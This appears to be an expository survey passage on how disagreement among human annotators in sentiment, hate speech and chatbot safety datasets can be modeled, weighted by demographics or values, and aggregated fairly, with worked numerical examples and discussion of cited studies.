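Latent clusters are groups of annotators who label alike, a unit between the individual and the demographic category. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), Belay, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labeled, grouped those who agreed most, and trained a model head for each group. Pooling labels this way helps when some annotators have labeled far fewer items than others. In their Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one annotator had labeled 46 percent of the tweets and another 4 percent.

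The study covers 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, but annotators could be grouped into clusters in only 15 of the datasets. In the other 25, the same few people had labeled everything, and each annotator counted as a cluster. Heads for clusters scored higher than heads for individuals in 11 of the 15.

Some of the largest gains were over models that had barely learned anything. On the Pidgin tweets, a model that always answered "negative" would have a macro-average F1 of about 24. The model trained on majority verdicts scored 23.5 and the one with individual heads 25.1, so the large lead for clusters, at 62.5, mostly reflects the failure of the other two. Belay and colleagues also score every model against the pool's own majority verdict, so a high score means that a model reproduces the pool's judgments well, including any skew in them.

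The researchers set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many viewpoints the pool contains. Each cluster gets one vote, whatever its size. On the Pidgin tweets, a cluster with 1,266 labels had as much influence as one with 9,736.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to represent varied preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that giving each group an equal vote makes the result depend on how an analyst draws the groups. In the strict-and-lenient pool, one vote for each type gives 0.50, which happens to be correct. If the analyst divides the lenient annotators into two clusters that judge alike, the average of the three clusters is 0.43, although no annotator's judgments have changed. If the population were 40 percent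 strict, the target would be 0.46 and both results would be wrong.

In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) trained models to predict each annotator's labels without demographic information. They then clustered the models' internal representations of each annotator-text pair, choosing the number of clusters that best separated the groups. In one of their datasets, 784 annotators judged whether sentences from news articles were politically biased.

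The number of clusters ranged from 5 to 19, depending on the model and on how the researchers compressed its numbers before clustering. Half of the 18 combinations of model and compression method gave 19, which may have been the largest number they tried. In the combination they judged best, 7 of the 19 clusters had a political make-up clearly different from the whole dataset's, and 4 had a different mix of education. So the method found some groups with a recognizable political character, but most clusters had none that was visible in the recorded attributes.

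These clusters would be hard to use as strata even if they were stable. They group pairs of one annotator and one article, so the same annotator can belong to different clusters for different articles. Because a cluster isn't a set of people, it has no population share to look up.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether clusters reappear in resampled data, carry over to new questions, and predict more than simple attributes or a few earlier answers would. A direct test would divide the items in half, cluster the annotators separately on each half, and count the pairs placed in the same cluster both times. In ordinary crowdsourced data, annotators may share too few items to be clustered at all. In DIVE, each annotator judged about 50 of the 1,000 images, so under random assignment two people would have only two or three images in common, too few to tell whether they judge alike.

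### Privacy

Demographic weighting requires only an annotator's labels and stratum, but modeling individuals requires a lasting record that links each person's judgments. The trained model can then imitate that person on subjects they never agreed to discuss. Davani and colleagues caution that modeling individuals is especially sensitive for hate speech and that developers should consider the size of the annotator pool. Models with a separate head for each annotator work best with a small pool and thousands of labels per person, which are also the conditions that protect anonymity least.

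Removing names may not be enough to keep annotators anonymous. Two of the 2025 competition's datasets have only four annotators each and list every annotator's gender, age, nationality and education, so a colleague might well recognize someone from these details. Clusters give some anonymity by merging several people's labels, but two of the three clusters for the Nigerian Pidgin tweets contain only three people each. If an annotator withdraws consent, a developer can delete that person's head or vector, but the shared encoder has already learned from their labels.

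## Studies that measure annotators' values directly

To weight strict and lenient annotators, a developer needs to know what share of the population is strict and what share is lenient. The developer might be able to estimate these shares by asking annotators and a random sample of the public the same questions about their values.

Researchers can find out what an annotator values by asking the person in a questionnaire, having a language model describe the person's values from past labels, or working out from the labels which rules the person seems to follow. Only the questionnaire works for people who have never labeled anything.

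### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), an early questionnaire study, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed hostility to Black people, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English but neither hostile nor vulgar. The annotators then answered questions about seven attitudes and their politics, race and gender. The table gives some of the results for the hostile posts.

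| Annotator characteristic | Correlation with racism rating | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 19% |
| Respect for tradition | −0.24 | 6% |
| Being a woman | about 0.17 | 3% |

The shares are squared correlations, so they give the proportion of the variation in annotators' average ratings of the five posts that attitudes explain. Averaging removes some of each person's inconsistency, so the same attitudes would explain less of the variation in single ratings. Even so, attitudes explained a far larger share than demographics did in a separate analysis of eight safety datasets by Saakyan and colleagues, where age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5 percent of the variation between annotators. Black and White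 annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the hostile posts.

Politics seems to matter here mainly as a proxy for racist beliefs. The two correlate at 0.70, and the published correlations imply that adding politics to the belief score raises the variance explained by less than 1 percentage point.

Conservatives rated the hostile posts as less racist than liberals did, but found the swearing more offensive. A pool with too few conservatives would be too strict about hostility to Black people and too lenient about swearing, and the two errors could offset each other in its overall average. Weighting by politics would reduce both errors, because an annotator's weight applies to all their labels.

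Sap and colleagues also had 173 annotators rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs and the belief that hate speech does harm again predicted how racist annotators rated hostile posts. To save time, the researchers asked only one question per attitude, the one whose answers had best predicted the ratings in the earlier study. This is sensible for prediction, but it favors questions close to the labeling task.

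Some of the attitude questions closely resembled the posts. One statement on the racist-beliefs scale is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Anyone who agrees with the statement probably sympathizes with the post, so the correlation partly measures the same opinion twice. The 641 annotators also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ratings.

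A trained system can match some annotators' views more closely than others'. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' racism ratings of hostile posts with the scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

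### Moral foundations

Questions about general moral values are less likely to duplicate the labeling question. The annotators of D3, the international dataset of offensive texts, answered a questionnaire on moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as protecting others from harm, treating people equally and respecting authority. *D3CODE* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, grouped the annotators into six clusters by their answers.

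One cluster agreed most with every foundation, and most of its members came from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The smallest cluster agreed least with most of the foundations, and most of its members came from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere. Moral values were therefore related to region, as expected from the effects of cultural zones in this dataset, but annotators from the same region were spread over several clusters.

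A cluster that agrees with everything may partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on every foundation and may also give high offensiveness ratings, whatever they value. The main evidence against this explanation comes from Maurer and colleagues, who split the annotators in D3 into two halves. Care, the concern with protecting others from harm, was the only annotator characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves. A general habit of choosing high numbers should have made the other foundations predictive too. But the statistical method used in this analysis shrinks small effects strongly, so an effect shared by several overlapping foundations could have appeared as an effect of care alone.

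### How much a long questionnaire explains

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the set of prompts with many inconsistent ratings, also has one of the fullest records of its annotators' values. The researchers designed it to include requests that people disagree about. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of the 62,612 results, mostly from the middle of that range and involving a variety of harms and values.

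One hundred Americans rated all 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They also reported ten background characteristics, including politics, religiosity and experience of online abuse, and completed questionnaires on basic values, moral foundations, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The questionnaires gave 21 psychological scores, which the researchers condensed into three broad dimensions. One contrasts respect for tradition and authority with a taste for pleasure and stimulation.

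| Predictors | Share of all variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Background characteristics and psychological dimensions | 2.3% |
| The same, with combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

The 6.9 percent is the traits' share of all the variation, including differences between mild and harmful prompts, which no annotator trait could explain. Leaving out the 27.3 percent associated with the prompts' features raises the traits' share to 9.4 percent of the rest. If prompts actually account for half of all the variation, the traits explain about 14 percent of the variation within a prompt. That is more than any single demographic attribute explained in the three datasets of Wang and colleagues, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

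Even these figures are probably too high. The 15,000 ratings come from only 100 people, and the final model used 24 traits and combinations of them. If 24 traits were assigned to 100 people at random, they would on average explain about 24 percent of the differences in average strictness, because a regression always fits some chance patterns. If, for example, those differences make up 15 percent of all the variation in ratings, random traits would explain 3.6 percent of the total, more than half of the reported 6.9 percent. The researchers' method reduces this problem by shrinking weak effects, but makes it worse by selecting the predictors from a list of 13 traits and their possible pairs. Testing the model on annotators it was not fitted to would show how much of the 6.9 percent is real.

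People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more rated requests to a chatbot as more harmful. More educated people, men and liberals rated them as less harmful, although liberals had been stricter than conservatives about posts hostile to Black people.

Traits also changed how much particular harms mattered to people. For instance, people who scored higher on one of the psychological dimensions, a loose contrast between authority and concern for others in general, reacted more to sexual content and less to harm to children. The effects were small, but they mean that a value doesn't make someone stricter or more lenient about every kind of harm.

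### Profiles written from past labels

A questionnaire can only cover values that its designers thought of. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, instead had a language model read a few of an annotator's past labels and write a short description of the values that might explain them. They trained a second model on half of the annotators to predict each person's other labels from this value profile, then tested it on the remaining annotators.

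The researchers measured how much each description of an annotator improved the predictions. A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the label the annotator actually chose. The usable information in a description is then

information = loss without the description − loss with it

Suppose the loss is 0.90 with no information about the annotator, 0.80 with the annotator's past labels and 0.83 with a profile written from those labels. The past labels then contain 0.10 units of usable information and the profile contains 0.07, so the profile keeps 70 percent of it.

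The best profiles, written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70 percent of the information in past labels on all four large datasets. This doesn't mean that values explain 70 percent of the variation. One of the four datasets has no human annotators and instead treats each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as an annotator with its own moral judgments.

The other three datasets allow a comparison with demographics. In a hate speech dataset and in DICES, the chatbot safety conversations, a full demographic profile added little information, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. In OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, the demographic profile was more informative than the value profile. The demographic profile included political affiliation, which helps predict political opinions. Combining the two kinds of profile generally gave the best predictions.

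Sorensen and colleagues then reduced the profiles to a few shared ones and assigned each annotator to the profile that best predicted some of their labels. On DICES, two shared profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information and predicted the remaining labels better than the annotators' country did. This comparison gives the profiles an advantage, because only the profiles were assigned using the annotators' own labels. With four profiles, each had nearly the same demographic mix. This is hard to reconcile with the large gap between Indian and American annotators that Saakyan and colleagues found in the same dataset, so country may still matter there.

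The two DICES profiles also raise doubt about whether the method finds values. One describes a person who has a high tolerance for offensive language and defines toxicity narrowly, and the other a person who reacts strongly to negativity and potential harm. These profiles describe lenient and strict labeling. They may predict well because they summarize the labels, without explaining why a person labels that way.

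Different values can lead to the same labels, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. For example, an annotator who flags jokes about priests may be devout or may dislike mockery of any kind. If the model wrongly infers that the annotator is devout, the error may do little harm when it predicts labels for similar jokes. But a developer who weighted the annotator by how many people are devout would be basing the weight on the wrong value.

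On PluriHarms, profiles kept less of the information. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 26.3 points on average when it had no information about the annotator. A profile reduced the error to 23.3 points, and the annotator's 100 past ratings reduced it to 19.6, so the profile gave 45 percent of the improvement that the past ratings did. This measure differs from Sorensen's, and Li and colleagues did not train the model to use profiles, which may explain part of the gap.

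### Rules inferred from labels

Researchers can also model how an annotator labels without attributing any values to the annotator. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simple "annotator policy model" to each person's labels. The model might be, for example, a short list of conditions under which that person calls a text unsafe.

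To build it, they had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases in an existing dataset, and they merged these into 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Software then marked which concepts each text contained. The policy model learned rules from an annotator's labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". A text counts as safe unless a rule applies, and the presence of a concept can never make it safer. The rules therefore can't directly represent an annotator who accepts a slur when a history lesson quotes it.

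The researchers first tested the method on language models acting as annotators, because they could control the models' instructions. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the policy models recovered the difference from the labels. For five language models with ordinary instructions, the policy models matched 71 to 83 percent of new labels.

They then studied the 123 people who had judged the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES dataset. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some seem to have marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't specify whether such replies were acceptable.

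So some disagreement that looks like a difference in values comes from misreading the task or from vague instructions. Weighting can amplify these mistakes, for example if older annotators misunderstood the task more often and each was given a weight of 2.5 because the pool had too few of them. But the 123 annotators include the 19 that other researchers exclude for low quality, so misreading may be less common among the rest.

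Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a policy model to the majority label in each demographic group. One rule applied to Millennials but not to older annotators. It picked out a conversation in which a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. With 350 conversations and many concepts to choose from, some such differences will arise by chance. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the Millennial group would show whether the rule is stable.

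The researchers suggest adding the special rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. Because a rule can only mark a text as unsafe, adding rules can only make the policy stricter. This approach suits a developer who wants any group's objection to count, but it would bias an estimate of the population's average.

### Population figures for values

The best-known source of population figures for values is the World Values Survey, which also provides the data for the map of cultural zones. It surveys people in many countries on subjects such as happiness, trust, religion and corruption. It can't show what share of people would score high on Sap's hate speech questions unless it includes them.

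The European Social Survey has 21 questions based on the same theory of basic values as a ten-item questionnaire in PluriHarms, but the wording and answer scales differ, so a score of 4 on one doesn't correspond to a score of 4 on the other. The PluriHarms annotators were also all in the United States, which the European survey doesn't cover.

If a survey includes a suitable question, a developer can put it to the annotators word for word and treat the answers as strata. With a random sample of 1,200 people, the standard error for a share of one half is only 1.4 percentage points. The survey's individual records also show how values combine with age or education, so the developer can weight by values and demographics together. Like demographic weights, these weights do not correct any selection error.

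The questions that best predict labels are often the least likely to have population figures. Maurer and colleagues also analyzed a large dataset of toxicity ratings in which annotators said whether they were fine with seeing each comment and whether it should be removed. Only these two annotator characteristics had an effect by themselves in all three samples the researchers drew. Unsurprisingly, people who wanted a comment removed rated it more toxic. Including such questions in a model can also make more general attitudes look irrelevant, because the answers already contain most of what those attitudes would predict.

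Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, built a questionnaire to explain hate speech judgments, with statements such as "This post encourages violence." The responses may help explain why annotators disagree about a post. But respondents in a national survey would have to see the post to rate such statements, so the survey might as well collect their labels directly.

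Political affiliation may be a reasonable compromise. In Sap's study, it predicted racism ratings better than race or gender did, and pollsters regularly measure it. Adding political variables also improved the weights in Pew's online surveys. But its meaning depends on the country, and an American party preference has no obvious equivalent in India.

### Errors in measuring values

People answer questions about values less reliably than questions about age, and even modest errors greatly weaken a correction. In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, the pool was 30 percent strict and flagged items at a rate of 0.42, while the population was half strict and would flag them at 0.50. Suppose a short questionnaire sorts people into the two types with some mistakes, at the same rate among annotators and the public:

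| People the questionnaire sorts correctly | Weighted flagging rate | Share of the skew removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 32% |
| 70% | 0.43 | 14% |

With 80 percent accuracy, the questionnaire classes 38 percent of the pool as strict, because it mistakes some lenient people for strict ones and some strict people for lenient ones. The pool then looks less skewed than it is, so the weights are too small. They also give extra influence to the misclassified lenient people. A longer questionnaire would help, but it takes time that the annotators could spend labeling.

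Errors may also differ between annotators and the public. People may give more respectable answers to an interviewer than to an online form. Opinions can change between a survey and the annotation work. In this example, an error of 5 percentage points in the share of strict people in the population shifts the corrected flagging rate by 2 points.

A value also doesn't always have the same effect on labels. The reversals between hostile posts, swearing and requests to a chatbot could come from one set of values applied to different content. A person may also set a value aside in some settings, such as by defending free speech in politics but expecting strict limits in a chatbot for children. Weights can handle such differences if each type of person in the pool labels the relevant content, but a developer can't use a value's measured effect on one kind of content to adjust labels on another.

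### Demographic cells that agree

Another approach is to infer values from demographics, but only where people with the same combination of attributes agree. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *DVMap*, using the World Values Survey. They described each respondent by 11 attributes, including country, age, income, religion and language, and selected 16 questions about values. If people with the same 11 attributes answered a question differently, the researchers discarded those answers. They used the rest to train language models to predict a person's answers from these attributes.

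The filter is less strict than it sounds. Only about 33 percent of the samples shared a profile with any other sample, and the rest passed automatically because there was no other respondent to compare them with. Two people with the same profile may also agree by chance. If a country's population divides 50, 30 and 20 percent among three answers, two randomly chosen people will agree 38 percent of the time.

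Filtering raised one model's accuracy from 46.5 to 47.9 percent. A larger model reached 48.6 percent on new profiles, about the same as the 48.5 percent GPT-4o reached without special training. The models got more than half of the test answers wrong, even though those answers had passed the same filter, so even 11 attributes leave much of a person's values undetermined. Accuracy was also much lower on questions that divided people more, where knowing someone's values would be most useful.

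Discarding groups whose members disagree with each other can distort an estimate of the population's average. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Nobody in one group objects to a certain kind of joke, and 60 percent of the other group do, so 30 percent of the population objects. Dropping the divided group gives an estimate of zero, and replacing its answers with its majority view gives 50 percent. Multilevel regression with post-stratification avoids both errors by estimating the rate of objection in each group instead of assigning the group a single answer.

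Zhu and colleagues' method predicts survey answers, so using it to correct labels would require a further step from values to labels, and each step loses information. If a demographic profile correlates at 0.4 with a value, the value correlates at 0.5 with the labels, and the profile affects labels only through that value, then the profile correlates at 0.2 with the labels and explains 4 percent of their variation. Inferring a value from demographics can add information from a large survey about combinations of attributes that are rare in the annotator pool. But it can't distinguish two annotators with the same profile, whereas asking them about the value directly could.

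## Normative arguments for and against counting groups

So far, a demographic category has counted as useful if it helps recover the labels the public would give. Other arguments for counting groups don't depend on that. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that people from different backgrounds should "be heard even if they often agree", whether or not demographics predict labels.

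### A claim to take part

In democratic theory, people who must live under a rule have a claim to help make it. A learned constraint is such a rule for everyone who uses the system. Whether this gives users a claim to be among the annotators depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact, such as a safe drug dose, or about what the public thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning the developer has a reason to follow their verdict because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees.

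Annotators have a claim to take part only if they have authority. Those who extend the developer's judgment should think like the developer, not like the public. Those who provide evidence about public opinion are usually chosen to be representative, but a few people who could guess public opinion accurately would do just as well. Those few couldn't replace a pool that has authority, which Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature". Such a pool has to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer has to agree to follow its decisions.

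Coyne recommends deciding different questions in different ways. The developer can decide whether its chatbot sounds formal or excited. Evidence about community standards should determine whether it is offensive to reproduce a word from a popular song. Public authority should determine whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 American election or refuses to answer.

Few annotator pools meet the conditions for authority. Dai and colleagues, for example, kept only candidates who agreed with the researchers' answer key. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgment, but it removes their independence. Coyne warns that a developer who presents such a pool as representing the public can appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping nearly all the control.

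This argument supports recruiting people more than it supports weighting them. Post-stratification may count an old annotator's label two and a half times, but no additional old person takes part. A panel drawn by lot fits the argument better. The lottery that Sana and colleagues used gives the person least likely to be picked as high a chance as the quotas allow, which protects people of scarce types from near-certain exclusion. But it draws only on volunteers, and most members of the panel that matched American adults lived outside the United States. This weakens the panel's claim to authority over Americans, even if it estimates their opinion well.

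A purely random draw would also give everyone an equal chance, without any categories. Quotas matter most for small panels, where a random draw is more likely to leave a group underrepresented. A group that forms 10 percent of the population would get no seat on 35 percent of random panels of ten, but would get less than half its share of seats on only 2 percent of random panels of 145.

### Categories that outsiders can check

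An outsider can compare the share of people over 55 in an annotator pool with a census and object if it is too low. Nobody outside the company can do this with a latent cluster, and users can't find out which cluster they would belong to. Fleisig and colleagues raise a similar worry about limits that emerge only from adding up labels. These limits are "hard to pinpoint, let alone contest", so they may last even when they are clearly unfair.

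Someone still has to choose the categories, and the choice can exclude people. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) discusses *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city that was as representative as possible of American life but had few Black or foreign-born residents. They asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth and left Black pupils' answers out of the table. Many readers thought the book described the whole country.

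The Lynds disclosed the omission in a note under the table, so later critics could see who was missing. A developer that publishes its strata and their sizes gives critics the same opportunity. But this argument supports any attribute that people can report about themselves and outsiders can look up. A question from a national survey of values meets that standard as well as age does, and both meet it better than a learned cluster.

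### Knowledge of particular harms

People who bear a harm may recognize it when others don't, but averaging labels gives their knowledge no extra weight. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers use "bias" to mean both distance from the average and prejudice. An annotator whose label is far from the average is biased in the first sense, but may know more about what a post means. In that case, the average could be the prejudiced judgment.

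Coyne argues that a pool of annotators meant to detect harms needs diversity more than proportional representation. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population may need far more than 1 percent of the places. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" tasks, such as setting a community's norms, to "expert-driven" ones, such as judging medical advice, and they count lived experience as a form of expertise. Researchers have found larger differences between groups when annotators judge content about their own group, which fits this view but doesn't show which group is right.

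Political theorists have long debated whether members of a group should represent it. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that they should under some conditions. Shared background is most worth its drawbacks when a group mistrusts outsiders, when its interests haven't yet formed into settled positions, or when a history of subordination has cast doubt on its members' ability to govern. Harms from chatbots could meet the second condition, since many are too new for any organization to have a settled position on them.

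However, Mansbridge's argument is partly about deliberation, in which representatives question one another and raise points nobody expected. An annotator usually picks one of two answers and never learns how that choice is used. A developer would have to let annotators explain their labels, criticize the instructions or propose new kinds of harm to get the same benefit.

In *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, Mansbridge (2015) also identifies a drawback: attention shifts from what representatives can do to where they come from. A developer could fill a quota with members of a group who have never encountered the harm in question. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she suggests that the effort put into this kind of representation should vary with the need for it. For annotation, that could mean recruiting heavily from a group for content that targets it and much less for questions about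 cooking.

### People as interchangeable members

Chasalow and Levy note that any claim of representativeness treats some people as interchangeable, at least for the purpose at hand. The evidence on disagreement within groups makes that assumption look doubtful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, objects to methods that simply divide annotators into group members and outsiders, because members differ among themselves.

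Disagreement within a group does not distort an average as long as the annotators from that group give the same mix of answers as the whole group. The argument that people have a right to take part does not require even this, because a person can have that right without being typical of any group.

The objection is much stronger when one person's label stands for the group's view of an item. *STAR* (2024), a method for testing chatbots, sends conversations that may harm a group to annotators from that group, matched by race, gender or both. Its instructions tell them they are best suited to judge "from the perspective of" their groups. The matching brings in people who may know the harm firsthand, but the instructions also ask them to guess what other members think. Asking many members for their own judgments would avoid this guessing.

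### Stereotypes

Using group averages also encourages people to treat individuals as examples of their group. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The companies cited Black Americans' higher average mortality, which they treated as permanent, although slavery had only recently ended and discrimination continued.

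Language models can exaggerate group differences even when nobody intends it. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models imitate individual voters and compared their votes with the ones people reported. The gap between men and women was about three times as large in the imitations as among real voters. Repeating the runs wouldn't have fixed this, because Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of respondents.

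The reply is that counting people differs from predicting their labels, because a developer who recruits women and asks for their labels can discover that they judge much as men do. The researchers also found the exaggeration by counting real labels by gender. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, since a system that shows a large difference on those questions is stereotyping.

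That doesn't fully remove the risk. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, a collection of essays on Mansbridge's argument, describes a dilemma for women in politics. Insisting that women represent women can suggest that all women are alike, while dropping the demand can help keep men in charge. Annotation has the same problem, and a developer can reduce it by reporting the spread of labels within each group as well as the average.

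### A few people standing for millions

Each of the 145 panelists stands for about 1.8 million of the roughly 260 million American adults. Statistically, this ratio matters little, because population size hardly affects the precision of a random sample. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of 145 would estimate its view with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But a group with 10 percent of the seats has only 14 or 15 panelists, so the standard error for that group is about 13 points.

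Recruiting more people from small groups helps correct skew but adds to those groups' burden. A group that forms 3 percent of the population would have 30 members in a proportional pool of 1,000, so a developer who wants 100 has to recruit more than three times the group's share. If the work is reading abuse aimed at that group, the people most exposed to the harm also do more than their share of the labeling. Fleisig and colleagues question whether this is fair if the group doesn't get a better service in return.

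A sample can also be accurate without giving anyone much influence. Chasalow and Levy describe how the United States Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer crop reporters who were chosen for their good judgment and spoke for their neighbors. It later turned to farmers who reported only on their own farms, and eventually to random samples. Random sampling addressed the inaccuracy of the earlier reports, but it ended long relationships between the department and its reporters and left farmers less involved in the process. Annotators in a representative pool are in the same position as the sampled farmers unless they have some say over the instructions or the use of their labels.

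### When a fair count still overrides a minority

Suppose that a group forms 10 percent of the population and flags a certain action by an AI system at a rate of 0.90, while everyone else flags it at 0.20. The pool matches the population exactly, has unlimited annotators and has no selection error. The average flagging rate is

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.27

and a majority rule permits the action. If the developer had left the group out altogether, the rate would have been 0.20 and the verdict the same. Including the group made the estimate more accurate by 7 points and changed nothing for its members.

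The average also doesn't show who objects, since a rate of 0.27 could equally mean that 27 percent of every group flags the action. For the majority rule to block the action, the developer would have to give the group about 43 percent of the total weight, counting each member nearly seven times as much as anyone else. Weighting the group this heavily may be defensible, but it would no longer be a correction for annotator skew.

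Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have other chances to be in the majority. A group that loses on nearly every item about a certain harm has less reason to accept the result. In that case the developer needs a different aggregation rule.

| Rule | Verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the population | Permit | The same minority can lose every time |
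| Veto if most members of any group object | Block | One group decides for everyone |
| Highest flagging rate in any group | 0.90, so block at most thresholds | Small samples push the highest rate up |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | Block | Most people may be dissatisfied |
| Block if over 25 percent of the population object | Block | Stricter on every item, and still misses smaller groups |

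A group veto gives the clearest protection, but someone has to decide which groups get one. Each added group also raises the chance of blocking something by accident. Suppose ten annotators from each of 20 groups rate an item that 40 percent of each whole group would flag, so no group has a majority that objects. There is still a 97 percent chance that most of the annotators sampled from at least one group will flag it. With 100 annotators per group, the chance falls to 29 percent.

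Using the highest flag rate of any group keeps more information than a veto. For instance, a developer could block only items that some group flags at a rate of 0.80 or more. But the same chance variation inflates the highest rate. With ten annotators per group, it would average about 0.69, even though every group's true rate is 0.40.

Some training methods instead aim to maximize how well the system serves the worst-served group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) gives MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization as examples. In a simple version of this rule, suppose that people who flag the action want the system to block it and everyone else wants the system to permit it. Permitting it satisfies 10 percent of the minority and 80 percent of the others, while blocking it satisfies 90 percent of the minority and 20 percent of the others. The lower figure is 10 percent for permitting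 and 20 percent for blocking, so the rule blocks the action, although this satisfies only 27 percent of the population. If only 5 percent of the majority flagged the action, the lower figure for blocking would fall to 5 percent, and the rule would permit the action over the objections of 90 percent of the minority. So unlike a veto, this rule doesn't guarantee a minority protection.

Lowering the threshold to 25 percent requires no group labels, but it also blocks items that a scattered 26 percent of people object to. A group half the size would still lose, because the average would be 0.235. Accurate counting matters more under this rule, because if the 10 percent group made up only 5 percent of the pool, the average would also be 0.235, and the system would permit an action that a representative pool would block.

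All these rules protect people who want more blocking, so they can work against a group when a filter removes its members' own speech, such as a reclaimed slur. Suvarna and colleagues found that group members were often more lenient than outsiders about posts on their own group. Protecting a group in such cases would mean letting it overrule a block, and two groups could then demand opposite verdicts on the same post.

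### Whose labels the majority verdict matches

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) ran an early test of whether majority verdicts favor some groups. They used 14,071 texts that 1,481 annotators labeled for positive or negative sentiment, with about four labels per text. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

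| Annotators | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| White | 0.42 |
| Black | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.40 |
| Liberal | 0.38 |

Agreement with the majority differed statistically significantly between White and Black annotators, but not by politics or gender. Individuals varied far more than these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 among White annotators and 0.27 among Black annotators. If agreement is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55 percent of the time. Around a third of all annotators had a kappa below 0.3, so majority voting overrode many people who can't be identified by race.

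The racial difference is also less certain than the significance test suggests. The test's reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If some people were counted more than once, the test overstates the evidence. With the same averages and spread but only 1,481 observations, the p-value would be about 0.10 instead of 0.02. The data also concern sentiment, so they don't show how well majority verdicts on harm match each group's judgments.

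*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared annotators' labels in four datasets with labels from three language models rather than with majority votes, so it addresses a related question but is not a replication. The models' agreement with annotators depended mainly on how much the annotators disagreed with one another about a text, and less on their demographics. The paper concludes that researchers can use such models to label social science data without substantial harm to any group's representation. This conclusion may be too strong, because disagreement about a text includes disagreement between groups. In the 10 percent example, the minority's objections raise the overall level of disagreement, so an analysis could attribute a model's failure to match the minority to disagreement in general.

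### Auditing by category

Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic attributes most defensible for defining a reference population and auditing a system against it. They warn against assuming that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint. Observed judgments, value profiles and learned representations can capture differences that demographic attributes miss. A developer could use both, counting and reporting results by category while training the model on finer differences within each.

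The argument for the audit uses two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent choose answer A, and in the other, 20 percent do. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second gets the overall share right, at 50 percent, but is wrong by 60 points about each group. The voter study found a milder case in real data, where Claude's error for the whole population never exceeded 3.1 points but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points.

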